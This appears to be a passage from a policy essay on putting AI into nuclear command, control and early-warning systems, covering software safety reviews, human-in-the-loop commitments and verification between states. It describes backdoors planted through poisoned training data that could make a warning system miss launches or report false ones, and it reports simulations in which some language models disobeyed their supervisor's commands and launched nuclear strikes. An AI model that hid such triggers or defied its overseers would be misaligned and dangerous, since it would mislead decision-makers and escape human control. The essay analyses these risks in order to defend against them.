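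A network that can only veto an action is also less dangerous than one that can authorize it. The manual already exempts some navigation components from the lighter independent review (NSATE) if their information serves only to stop a launch or release and the system doesn't use it to confirm the target's location. A developer might argue for the same treatment of a veto-only network, as long as it couldn't veto a Safing Command. A false veto would make the weapon less reliable, which the Air Force doesn't count as a safety problem.

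The manual also gives developers a reason to keep people involved. Software that helps a person guard a weapon system calls for NSATE, but software that guards it alone calls for NSCCA. A network that pointed out suspicious movements on camera to a guard would therefore get the lighter review, which doesn't look for sabotage. This makes sense only if the guard would notice an intruder the network had learned to ignore.

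The Department of Energy's order on nuclear explosive operations, which cover hands-on work with the weapons, ranks removing a hazard first, then engineered barriers, preferably passive ones, and then procedures that people must follow. By that ranking, leaving the network unconnected is better protection than telling people to check its advice.

### Advice on the other side of the partition

Partitions protect the path from a person's decision to the weapon, but not the decision itself. The manual requires two distinct human actions before the system issues the final, irreversible signal for launch or release. If both actions depend on the same misleading display, the second adds no safety.

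Much of the software that informs such decisions is outside the manual's scope. For example, software for planning aircraft missions needs no nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the target. The operator's entry would still establish human intent if a network recommended the target.

Most proposals for AI in nuclear systems belong here. The US network for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has more than 200 components. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, reports that parts of the network, such as early-warning sensors, already use simpler forms of AI. Air Force and Space Force officials see AI as useful for speeding up decisions, processing intelligence, making sure orders arrive, and managing maintenance, according to Trevithick (2025), *How The Military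 Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. They also stressed that a machine alone would never decide to use a nuclear weapon.

Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control at the State Department, says in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI* that banning AI from all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI could greatly improve early warning, but he wants the president to keep the decision to use a weapon. Agahi (2026) also thinks, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information.

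There is broad agreement that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi issued a simpler joint statement to that effect in 2024. Congress wrote in its defence law for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's decisions. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

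These commitments cover who decides, but a hidden function could affect what that person knows. If a warning network had a trigger that made it miss certain launches or report some that hadn't happened, the president would still make the decision, but with wrong information. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that poisoned training data can plant backdoors in such systems, and that these can go unnoticed because large models are opaque. It rates using AI to model ageing warheads as less risky, partly because that work stays within the Department of Energy, although an insecure model could leak weapon secrets.

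That department's weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, expects to use AI widely in design and manufacturing. The Washington Times (2025) quotes an official who expected it to become "an indispensable tool" there. Engineers can test a suggested material or part before they use it, but a warning system has no comparable check because its answer may first matter during a real attack.

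In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams questions whether human control means much when decision-makers rely on AI assessments and have too little time to question them. She warns that safety reviews may no longer be able to assume that people can adequately test the technology, and calls for every nuclear-armed state's systems to undergo independent reviews that take AI into account. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* extends the concern to command systems for conventional forces, which can also push a crisis towards escalation, and recommends that staff keep the skills to challenge a machine's output.

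Experiments give some reason for caution about models that recommend actions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes simulations in which twelve language models played national decision-makers. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The models are now old and had not been trained for the role, but the results show that a model can disobey a command in a simulated crisis even if nobody planted a backdoor.

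A more specific safeguard would be to require independent evidence. The Air Force's manual relaxes its review of navigation components if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different physical effects, such as radar and motion sensors, but it calls for the strictest review of the software that combines them. A warning system could follow the same pattern, with a network interpreting one kind of sensor, conventional software interpreting another, and a short, readable program comparing their results. If each source raised a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, both would do so together in about one case in a million. This calculation wouldn't apply to two networks trained on the same poisoned data, because they could fail together.

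All these safeguards depend on a government inspecting its own systems, and inspecting another country's is much harder. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that the difficult part of the shared US and Chinese commitment is ensuring that each side lives up to it, since both keep their military use of AI secret. Inspectors under an earlier treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring its neutrons, as Help Net Security explains, but weights have no such signature.

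In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a 2026 opinion column in Townhall, a former nuclear war planner dismisses the inspection of every line of code as a fantasy. He proposes treaties that restrict things that governments can observe, such as computing power, military deployment and prohibited missions.
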